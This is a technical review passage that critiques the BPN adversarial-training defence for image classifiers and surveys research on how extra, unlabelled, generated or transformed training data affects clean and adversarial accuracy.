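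| Adversarial accuracy, BPN | 99.27% | 92.07% | 79.92% |

BPN recovered the smallest share of the lost accuracy on TinyImageNet, where the drop was largest. It was still 43.6 points less accurate there than the ordinary network trained on clean images. The gains in clean accuracy range from about 3.6 to 9 standard errors, so the choice of test images doesn't explain them. Chance differences between training runs might still explain part of them.

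The MNIST gain is also uncertain because the 2019 version gives BPN's clean accuracy as 97.72% instead of 97.32%, which would raise the recovered share to 63%. In that version, the two-factor bias worked better on MNIST and the plain bias worked better on FashionMNIST, and Wen and Itti concluded that the choice should depend on the dataset. If they chose the better bias for each dataset by its test results, the figures slightly overstate BPN's performance.

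BPN still shows signs of label leaking. Its adversarial accuracy divided by its clean accuracy is 1.02 on MNIST, 1.29 on FashionMNIST and 3.86 on TinyImageNet. The first two ratios are slightly lower than the ordinary network's, but the third is higher, up from 3.67. BPN misclassified at least 5,923 of the 10,000 TinyImageNet photographs when they were clean but classified them correctly after the attack. Compared with the ordinary network, it gained 11.4 points on attacked photographs and only 2 on clean ones, which suggests it mainly became better at using the perturbations.

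In the 2019 version, Wen and Itti describe the perturbations in their adversarial training images as fixed and precomputed, whereas those in the biases change during training. This weakens the earlier inference from the test results that training used fresh perturbations. If the test perturbations were precomputed in the same way, an accuracy of 99% would show only that the network recognised a familiar kind of perturbation. However, Wen and Itti call their attack white-box, which implies that they computed the test perturbations against each finished network.

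After mixed training, BPN's clean accuracy was higher than the ordinary network's by 0.04 points on MNIST, 0.16 on FashionMNIST and 0.28 on TinyImageNet. Each difference is less than half its standard error, so these results give no evidence that BPN helps on clean images once the training set includes them. BPN's advantage against FGSM on TinyImageNet, 88.16% compared with 85.75%, is too large for sampling error to explain.

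### One bias for opposite perturbations

The cancellation argument has a problem even with the four-pixel classifier from the first section. An FGSM step with a budget of 0.1 lowers the score of a class A image by 0.8 and raises the score of a class B image by the same amount. A bias of +0.8 cancels the attack on class A but raises the class B score by another 0.8. The table shows the effect of this bias on the two images used earlier.

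| Image | Clean | Attacked | Clean, with the bias | Attacked, with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.7 | −0.1 (wrong) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Class B | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.7 (wrong) |

The bias restores the attacked class A image to its clean score. It also doubles the shift in the class B image, so an attack that had failed now succeeds. When the two classes have equal numbers of images, the average shift is zero, so a shared bias has nothing to cancel.

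A deep network could behave differently, because an attack might shift the activations of all classes partly in the same direction. A bias could remove that common part. But the biases also apply to clean images, which have no perturbation to cancel, so they would push those activations away from their usual values. If the network trained only on adversarial examples and the biases cancelled the perturbations perfectly, the later layers would learn from clean activations but receive shifted ones on clean test images. Cancellation alone therefore doesn't explain why clean accuracy rose.

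The 2019 version makes the same argument with adversarial perturbations in the biases, which is even stranger because two perturbations that both raise the loss would normally add up. They could cancel in a network that leaks labels, as the one-input example shows. After the FGSM step, z is 0.3 and the loss for class A falls as z rises further, so a bias perturbation that raises the loss moves z back towards its value for the clean image. For class B, the bias would have to move z in the opposite direction, and a single bias can't do both.

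### Whether diversity increased

Even perfect cancellation would only give the network the clean originals of its training images, the same images used in clean-only training. The training set would cover no more of the variation among real images than before, so the proposed benefit would come from putting clean images back into training rather than from greater data diversity.

The variety of perturbations could increase. Wen and Itti list four kinds of example that the network would meet in mixed training: clean and adversarial images, each with and without the perturbation from the biases. But the biases are never switched off, so the network meets only two kinds at any moment. The biases do change during training, but so do those of an ordinary network.

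Wen and colleagues measured neither the diversity of the training examples nor the distance between attacked and clean activations. The cancellation would be easy to test with a trained network. For each image, let δ* be the shift that the attack causes in a layer's weighted inputs, and let c be the amount by which the layer's biases changed during training. The biases bring the attacked image closer to its clean activations only if

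$$\|\delta^* + c\| < \|\delta^*\|, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta^* \cdot c < -\tfrac{1}{2}\|c\|^2$$

One could measure how often cancellation happens by counting the images that meet this condition in BPN and in the ordinary network. If the share were no higher in BPN, the first step of the explanation would be wrong.

Diversity needs a separate measure, such as the average distance between the activations of different training images from the same class, divided by the average distance between classes to remove the effect of overall scale. If the explanation is right, this ratio should be larger in BPN for the same set of images, and clean accuracy should rise with it across repeated training runs.

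Someone could also freeze the trained BPN's weights and retrain only its biases by ordinary gradient descent on the same adversarial examples. If clean accuracy on MNIST stayed near 97.3%, the improvement would lie in the weights and would not depend on the stored perturbations at test time.

The experiment also lacks two controls beyond the ordinary network, whose biases follow ordinary gradient descent. One would apply the sign rule in the reverse direction, and the other would move each bias up or down at random by the same amount. If both improved clean accuracy as much as the original rule, the direction of the perturbations would not explain the gain, and noise in the biases would be a better explanation.

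### Attacks on the finished network

After adversarial-only and mixed training, Wen and colleagues tested BPN only against FGSM, so those results provide little evidence about robustness. After clean-only training, they used a wider range of attacks. Some limited the change to each pixel (L∞), as is usual, while others limited the perturbation's L2 size or its L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes.

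| Attack after clean-only training | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, BPN | TinyImageNet, ordinary | TinyImageNet, BPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17.53% | 98.35% | 1.29% | 52.39% |
| PGD, L∞ | 2.18% | 95.41% | 0.00% | 44.37% |
| PGD, L2 | 97.26% | 98.52% | 15.11% | 16.23% |
| PGD, L1 | 98.91% | 98.64% | 15.12% | 16.23% |
| Basic iterative, L2 | 97.24% | 98.52% | 15.11% | 16.23% |
| Basic iterative | 9.74% | 11.35% | 0.5% | 5.9% |

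The other rows make the results in the first two hard to believe. Both are remarkably high for a network trained on no adversarial examples, and the 95.41% against 40-step PGD on MNIST is even higher than the 93.2% that Mądry and colleagues reached by training against that attack.

On TinyImageNet, BPN's accuracy was 16.23% under the L2 attack and 44.37% under the L∞ attack, although both had a budget of 0.3. A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.3 can't change any single value by more than 0.3, so it also fits the L∞ budget. BPN's true accuracy within the L∞ budget is therefore at most 16.23%, and the 44.37% overstates it by at least 28 points. The L∞ attack missed these perturbations even though it could change every value by up to 0.3, or 76.5/255. An L2 budget of 0.3, spread evenly over the 12,288 values of a TinyImageNet photograph, changes each value by only 0.7/255.

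The identical scores for the three attacks are odd, because an L1 budget of 0.3 allows even less change than an L2 budget of 0.3. The actual settings may differ from those the paper describes. If so, the bound of 16.23% wouldn't hold, but the other figures wouldn't be trustworthy either.

The last row raises similar doubts. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones and 974 eights, so a network that answered "1" for every digit would score 11.35%, and one that answered "8" would score 9.74%. A constant answer on TinyImageNet would score 0.5%. Three of the four networks seem to have given the same answer for every image under this attack. The lack of a random start can't by itself explain the gap between 11.35% here and 95.41% against PGD. Either the two attacks had different budgets or PGD failed to find the damaging perturbations.

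Wen and colleagues describe BPN's scores against the L2 and L1 attacks as moderate and suggest using PGD to update the biases. They also say BPN was more accurate than the ordinary network against all six attacks, but on MNIST it was slightly less accurate against the L1 attack.

The BPN researchers did not design an adaptive attack, meaning one tailored to their defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call adaptive attacks the de facto standard for evaluating defences. They broke thirteen published defences, even though the original evaluations had attempted such attacks.

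BPN should be easy to attack directly, since its biases are constants once training ends. Overconfidence is a likely obstacle, because if the scores are very large, the computed gradient of the loss can be exactly zero, and FGSM then leaves the image unchanged. An attack that compares the scores directly, without turning them into probabilities, avoids this. Two other useful tests would be perturbations computed on an ordinary network of the same design and an L∞ budget above 0.5, where accuracy above chance would mean the attack had failed.

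There appears to be no published replication of the defence and no public code to settle the direction of the bias update. Later researchers have been interested in BPN for its original purpose. *CLR Channel wise Lightweight Reprogramming for Continual Learning* (2023) describes it as an efficient way to adapt a network to a new task by tuning one bias per neuron, and credits it with good results in lifelong learning.

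## What more varied training data recovers

Wen and colleagues attribute their modified network's higher clean accuracy to more diverse training examples. Greater diversity can mean more distinct real images, more transformed or generated versions of existing images, or more kinds of perturbation on the same images.

The evidence is strongest for adding more photographs. On CIFAR-10, adding half a million cut the clean-accuracy gap between TRADES and clean-only training from 11.2 points to 6.7. But TRADES includes a term for clean images in its loss, as do several of the other methods below, so these gains don't show that extra data alone would recover the accuracy lost by training only on adversarial examples.

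### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples needed for clean and adversarial accuracy in a simple model of the data. Each example is a list of d numbers, made by adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each entry of a fixed vector, which is θ* for class A and −θ* for class B. The length of θ* is √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in magnitude.

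If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single labelled example is enough for a clean error of 1% or less. The classifier simply uses that example as its weights, with the sign reversed if it came from class B. Robustness needs many more. For a budget ε that is not too small, the number of examples n needed for low adversarial error satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

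where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, so a better training method can't avoid it.

Suppose d is one million (roughly the number of values in a 577 by 577 pixel colour photograph), every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, σ is 20 and the budget is 0.25. The classifier averages its training examples after reversing the sign of those from class B.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
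|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | About 0% |
| 16 | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 83% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

With one training example, noise makes the average absolute weight about 16, although the true value is 1. On a clean image, the errors in a million weights largely cancel. An attacker can make them add up instead, lowering the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The attack subtracts 4 per entry, while the real signal adds 1. With 25 examples, the average absolute weight is 3.3, and the loss per entry falls to 0.82.

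Robustness can require fewer examples when images are black and white. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a data model in which every entry is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers still need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each entry to one of these values does not, because rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed. This may be one reason why PGD training reduces clean accuracy so little on MNIST.

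Photographs behave more like the noisy model. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10. It fitted the attacked training images completely but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with more training images well before adversarial accuracy did.

Clean accuracy never falls in the table above, so none of this yet explains its loss. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* notes that, with unlimited data, this model allows a classifier that is both accurate and robust. A shortage of examples must have some further effect to make a robust classifier less accurate on clean images.

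### How correct extra examples can do harm

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* shows that training on perturbed examples can raise clean error even when every example has the correct label. The paper studies linear regression without noise, where the true rule has no error on clean or perturbed inputs. Overlapping classes, wrong labels and limited capacity therefore can't cause the loss. Clean error can rise because a learner with few examples has to choose among many rules that fit them all.

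The paper's simplest case has three inputs, and the true output is the sum of the first and third. The only clean training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Training finds the smallest weights that fit this example, which are 1 for the third input and 0 for the others.

If we also add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct output of 1, the smallest weights that fit give the first two inputs 0.5 each. The first weight is now closer to its true value and the second is further away. If the second input varies much more than the first, say with a variance of 10 instead of 1, the harm from the second weight outweighs the benefit from the first.

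| Training | First weight (true value 1) | Second weight (true value 0) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean example only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Extra example added | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Extra example, with robust self-training | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Repeating the extra example any number of times would change nothing. Adding (1, −1, 0) with its correct output would reduce the error to zero, because only one set of weights fits all three examples. The paper proves generally that extra examples can't raise the clean error if the whole training set covers every direction in which inputs can vary, so the useful kind of diversity in this model is the number of directions covered.

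A second example looks more like adversarial training. The true function is a staircase that equals 0 for inputs from 0 up to 1, equals 1 for inputs from 1 up to 2, and so on. The clean training points are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the learner draws the smoothest curve through them. That curve is a straight line, so it also gives the right answer at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where there are no clean training points.

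Suppose training also includes every position up to half a step to the right of each point, with the correct labels. The curve must now be flat from 4 to 4.5. The smoothest continuation stays flat, so the curve predicts 4 at position 9, where the correct value is 9. Learning the local shape of a few steps has made the curve lose the overall slope. Training points on the missing steps would correct this, but more perturbed copies of the first five points would not.

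The researchers looked for the same pattern on CIFAR-10, training a small residual network on sets of 1,250 to 50,000 images. The clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and clean-only training shrank as the training set grew. With all 50,000 images, the gap was 0.5 points at a budget of 1/255 and 1.9 points at 2/255. These budgets are small because the network was too small to fit stronger attacks. Clean images had half the weight in the loss.

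### When more images turn a gain into a loss

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* reports what seems to be the opposite trend. Its networks trained only on PGD examples, so it is a more direct test of adversarial-only training. With few training images, these networks were more accurate on clean test images than networks trained only on clean images, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, they lost this advantage and became less accurate than the networks trained on clean images.

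The researchers suggest that perturbations work like data augmentation when images are scarce. A network that has seen only a few digits benefits from learning that small changes don't matter. Once there are enough images to learn this anyway, restricting which features the network can use hurts accuracy more than the perturbations help. How much accuracy is lost depends on how large the perturbations are allowed to be.

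| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy, clean-only training | Clean accuracy, PGD-only training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | +0.05 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | −1.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | −2.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | −12.63 |

The two trends could be parts of one curve. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* cites a theoretical result that, for weak attacks, the gap first widens with more data and then closes. The image experiments can't confirm this because they differ in their budgets, networks and loss functions.

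Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) report that result in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*. They also found that more data can make clean performance worse without limit if the attack is strong. They minimise a purely adversarial loss, but on artificial data.

Their main model is similar to the one from 2018, and a version with a single input shows the effect. Its average is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier multiplies the input by a weight of limited size, and the loss is minus the score of the true class. Let u be the average of the training inputs after reversing the sign of those from class B. The average worst-case loss for a weight w is then

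$$-w u + \varepsilon |w|$$

This is lowest at a non-zero weight only if |u| is larger than ε. Otherwise the best weight is zero, and the classifier can only guess. The table shows the expected clean accuracy. No linear classifier can exceed 69% on this task.

| Training examples | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 56% |
| 4 | 62% | 56% |
| 16 | 66% | 53% |
| 100 | 69% | 50% |

At a budget of 0.5, more examples help because u settles near 1, well above the budget. At a budget of 1.5, the classifier uses the input only when noise pushes u above 1.5. More examples remove that noise, so the classifier learns more reliably to ignore the input, which is its only evidence.

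Min and colleagues also describe an intermediate range of budgets in which clean loss falls, rises and falls again as data are added. Under this loss, that result depends on a doubtful formula for the weight. When u is smaller in size than the budget, the formula sets the weight to its limit, with the opposite sign from u. If u is 0.5, the budget is 0.9 and the weight limit is 1, this weight gives a worst-case loss of 1.4, while a weight of zero gives a loss of 0. Using the zero weight removes the intermediate rise from this model, but the weak and strong cases remain. The effect may still be real under other losses, because Min and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in simulations that count classification errors directly.

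Another of their models shows the harm geometrically. It has 100 pairs of images, each with one image from each class and a small gap between the two. The boundary starts halfway between them. If the budget is larger than the gap, protecting a training image pushes the boundary past its partner, so the classifier gets the partner wrong even when it is clean. Pairs with no image in the training set keep the halfway boundary and stay correct. The expected clean error therefore rises with the number of training examples, from 4.8% after 10 to 32% after 100 and 50% after 1,000.

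Min and colleagues present this as a conceptual model, not a description of real images, but the condition is relevant at very large budgets. The smallest gap that Yang and colleagues measured between classes on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, so a budget of 0.3 exceeds it for at least one pair. More photographs therefore might not restore clean accuracy at the budget Wen and colleagues used.

### Extra photographs without labels

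More labelled photographs are expensive, but a network can supply the labels itself. Carmon and colleagues used this idea in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Their method, robust self-training, has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled clean images, and use it to label a large collection of unlabelled ones.
2. Train a new network for robustness on both sets, using the true labels where they exist and the predicted labels elsewhere.

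The staircase shows why this could recover clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the clean-only line already gives the right answer on the missing steps, so it can label them. The robust curve must then pass through those points too, so it can no longer stay flat after the fourth step. In the three-input example, self-training keeps the weights close to those of the clean-only learner and penalises changes to a weight more heavily when its input varies more, which is why the second weight falls from 0.5 to 0.09.

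For noise-free linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proves that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary learner that supplied the labels. The self-trained model's adversarial error equals its clean error.

The same paper tests the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, an uncurated collection. All the networks use the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, and the attack is PGD at 8/255.

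| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Clean only, with self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD only | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Consistency under attack only | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |

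Robust self-training raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points with PGD and 5.7 with TRADES, and it also raised adversarial accuracy. The extra images helped clean-only training too, which reached 96.4%. Compared with clean-only training on the same images, the gap in clean accuracy shrank by about two fifths with each method, from 7.9 to 4.6 points with PGD and from 11.2 to 6.7 with TRADES.

The PGD comparison changes two things at once. The baseline, from Mądry and colleagues, was trained only on adversarial examples, whereas the self-trained network used extra images and gave clean and attacked images equal weight. Training on clean images could by itself account for a gain in clean accuracy of this size. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, moving from PGD-only to half-clean batches at 8/255 raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points with no new images. But that change also lowered adversarial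 accuracy by 4.4 points, while self-training raised it by 12.7, so the extra images must have contributed to the gain in adversarial accuracy.

The TRADES comparison is easier to interpret because the loss includes a term for clean images whether or not the extra images are used. It shows that more images help a network that already trains on clean ones.

The last row of the table suggests that extra images alone are not enough. That method used the same 500,000 images without predicted labels, and only to train the network to give the same answer before and after an attack. Its clean accuracy was 83.2%, slightly below that of TRADES without extra data. Clean accuracy seems to recover when the new images are combined with labels from a network trained only on clean images, which is good at classifying them. Some of the benefit may therefore come from what that network learned.

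At smaller perturbation budgets, robust self-training gave higher clean accuracy than clean-only training without extra images. For the small residual network, clean accuracy was 94.63% after clean-only training, 92.69% after adversarial training at 2/255, and 95.15% after robust self-training. The gain over clean-only training doesn't prove that robust training no longer lowers clean accuracy, because the clean-only network did not get the extra images. The benefit of robust self-training, in percentage points, was about three times as large with small labelled sets as with large ones.

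Other experiments confirm that the images matter more than accurate labels, at least for robustness. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) started with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added unlabelled ones, which raised adversarial accuracy by 21.7%. That was over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) studies the question in theory, for a mixture of two noisy classes like the one at the start of this section. It shows that with enough unlabelled examples, learning a robust classifier is almost as easy as learning an ordinary one.

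### Generated and transformed images

A generative model can produce new training images without any new photographs. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained generative models only on the original training set and added the generated images to it (*Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 2021). Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reached 66.10%, which was 8.96 points above the previous best without outside photographs and higher than most earlier results that used them.

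*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) raised the figure to 70.69% with images from newer diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise step by step.

These gains are in adversarial accuracy, which is only a lower bound on clean accuracy. The bound of 70.69% is far below the 87.3% that PGD-only training had reached on clean images in 2017, so these figures can't show how much of the lost clean accuracy the generated images recovered.

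Generated images can also improve robustness without adding much new information about the world. The generative model was trained only on the original images, so its output can't contain kinds of cat that were missing from them. Gowal and colleagues even improved robustness with unrealistic images sampled from random noise. Any extra image may help because the network must keep its answer stable around that image too, which discourages it from memorising individual training images. That could make the network more robust without teaching it much about unusual clean images.

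Until 2021, ordinary augmentation, such as cropping or recolouring images, had mostly failed to help in adversarial training. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that it could significantly improve robustness when combined with weight averaging. The benefit of varying images this way therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training method.

Rotations and shifts give a clearer result for clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of their width. Some networks were trained on a random transformation of each image, and others on the most damaging of ten transformations.

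| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| No added rotations or shifts | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Random transformation | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Worst of ten | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Random, with robust self-training | 95.8% | 70.9% |
| Worst of ten, with robust self-training | 95.8% | 75.1% |

Training on damaging rotations did not lower clean accuracy. Unlike tiny pixel changes, rotations and shifts also occur among the test photographs, so learning to ignore them may help with ordinary images. Whether a worst-case loss reduces clean accuracy therefore depends on which changes the attacker can make.

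### Recordings that differ from the training data

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training improved clean performance on a realistic task. They trained two kinds of network to recognise bird species from spectrograms, which are images of how the pitches in a recording change over time. The training recordings focused on individual birds. The test recordings came from microphones left in the field, which often pick up several species at once along with wind and traffic.

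The researchers compared two attacks. One raised the classification loss, as FGSM and PGD do, and the other changed the network's internal representation of the sound as much as possible. On average, training with the first attack improved mean average precision on unperturbed test recordings by up to 10.5%, and training with the second improved it by up to 7.9%. This metric scores how well the network ranks the recordings that contain each species. The gains are relative, so 10.5% would raise a score of 0.40 to 0.44. The ordinary networks used for comparison had the same preprocessing, augmentation and optimiser settings.

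The tests differ, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the photograph experiments. CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same source, so a faint pattern that helps in training also helps in the test. But a faint pattern produced by one kind of microphone may be useless on recordings made in the field. Adversarial training discourages reliance on such patterns, which could explain the gain.

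The method of Heinrich and colleagues is based on TRADES and also perturbs the network's weights during training. Its loss includes the clean recordings, so the result doesn't show what would happen without them. It does show that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy even when the training set isn't very small.

### More variety among perturbations

Applying new kinds of perturbation to the same images is the easiest way to add variety, but also the least useful once the attack is strong. The min-max objective already covers every perturbation within the budget, so if the attack finds the worst one, no other can raise the loss further. New kinds of perturbation can only help by exposing high-loss points that the attack would otherwise miss.

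Random budgets and random starting points can matter a great deal with FGSM, because they make the end point of the attack less predictable and so harder for the network to exploit. They help by correcting a weakness in the attack rather than by making up for a shortage of images.

The theory at the start of this section also suggests that the shortage of images is a separate problem. The proof of the lower limit on the number of examples needs only one perturbation per class, so robust learning takes many examples even when the attacker doesn't vary the perturbation within a class. Showing the learner other perturbations of the same few examples wouldn't reduce the noise in its estimate of θ*. In the staircase example, perturbed copies of the same five points caused the error.

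The attack's target can still affect clean performance, as the bird-sound results show. But that experiment only compared two attacks used separately. It didn't test whether combining them would work better than using either alone.

### A label cue in every image

More images are even less likely to help if the network predicts the label from the perturbation. In adversarial-only training, every new image gets its own perturbation, computed from its true label, so the perturbation is as reliable a cue in five million images as in 50,000.

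In the one-input example from the section on label leaking, a network that relied only on z would fit the FGSM examples equally well no matter how large the training set was, and its accuracy on clean images would still be no better than chance.

Extra data could even make the network more likely to rely on the cue z, because memorising five million photographs takes far more capacity than memorising 50,000, while reading z takes the same few parameters either way.

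With frozen perturbations, more data makes the learner more likely to learn the wrong rule. Suppose a weak feature averages 0.1 times the label on clean images, with a standard deviation of 1, and the attack shifts that average to −0.1 times the label. A learner that estimates the feature's direction from perturbed examples gets the right sign only through sampling noise, which averages out as examples are added. It gets the wrong sign 54% of the time with one example, 84% with 100, and 99.9% with 1,000.

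Varying the size of the training set would therefore help separate these causes in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Someone could train the ordinary LeNet on 6,000, 20,000 and 60,000 FashionMNIST images, using clean images only, FGSM examples only and PGD examples only, with the same number of updates each time. If a shortage of images causes most of the loss, the gap in clean accuracy should narrow with both attacks as the training set grows. If it narrows with PGD but stays near 24 points with FGSM, the cue in the perturbations is the more likely cause.
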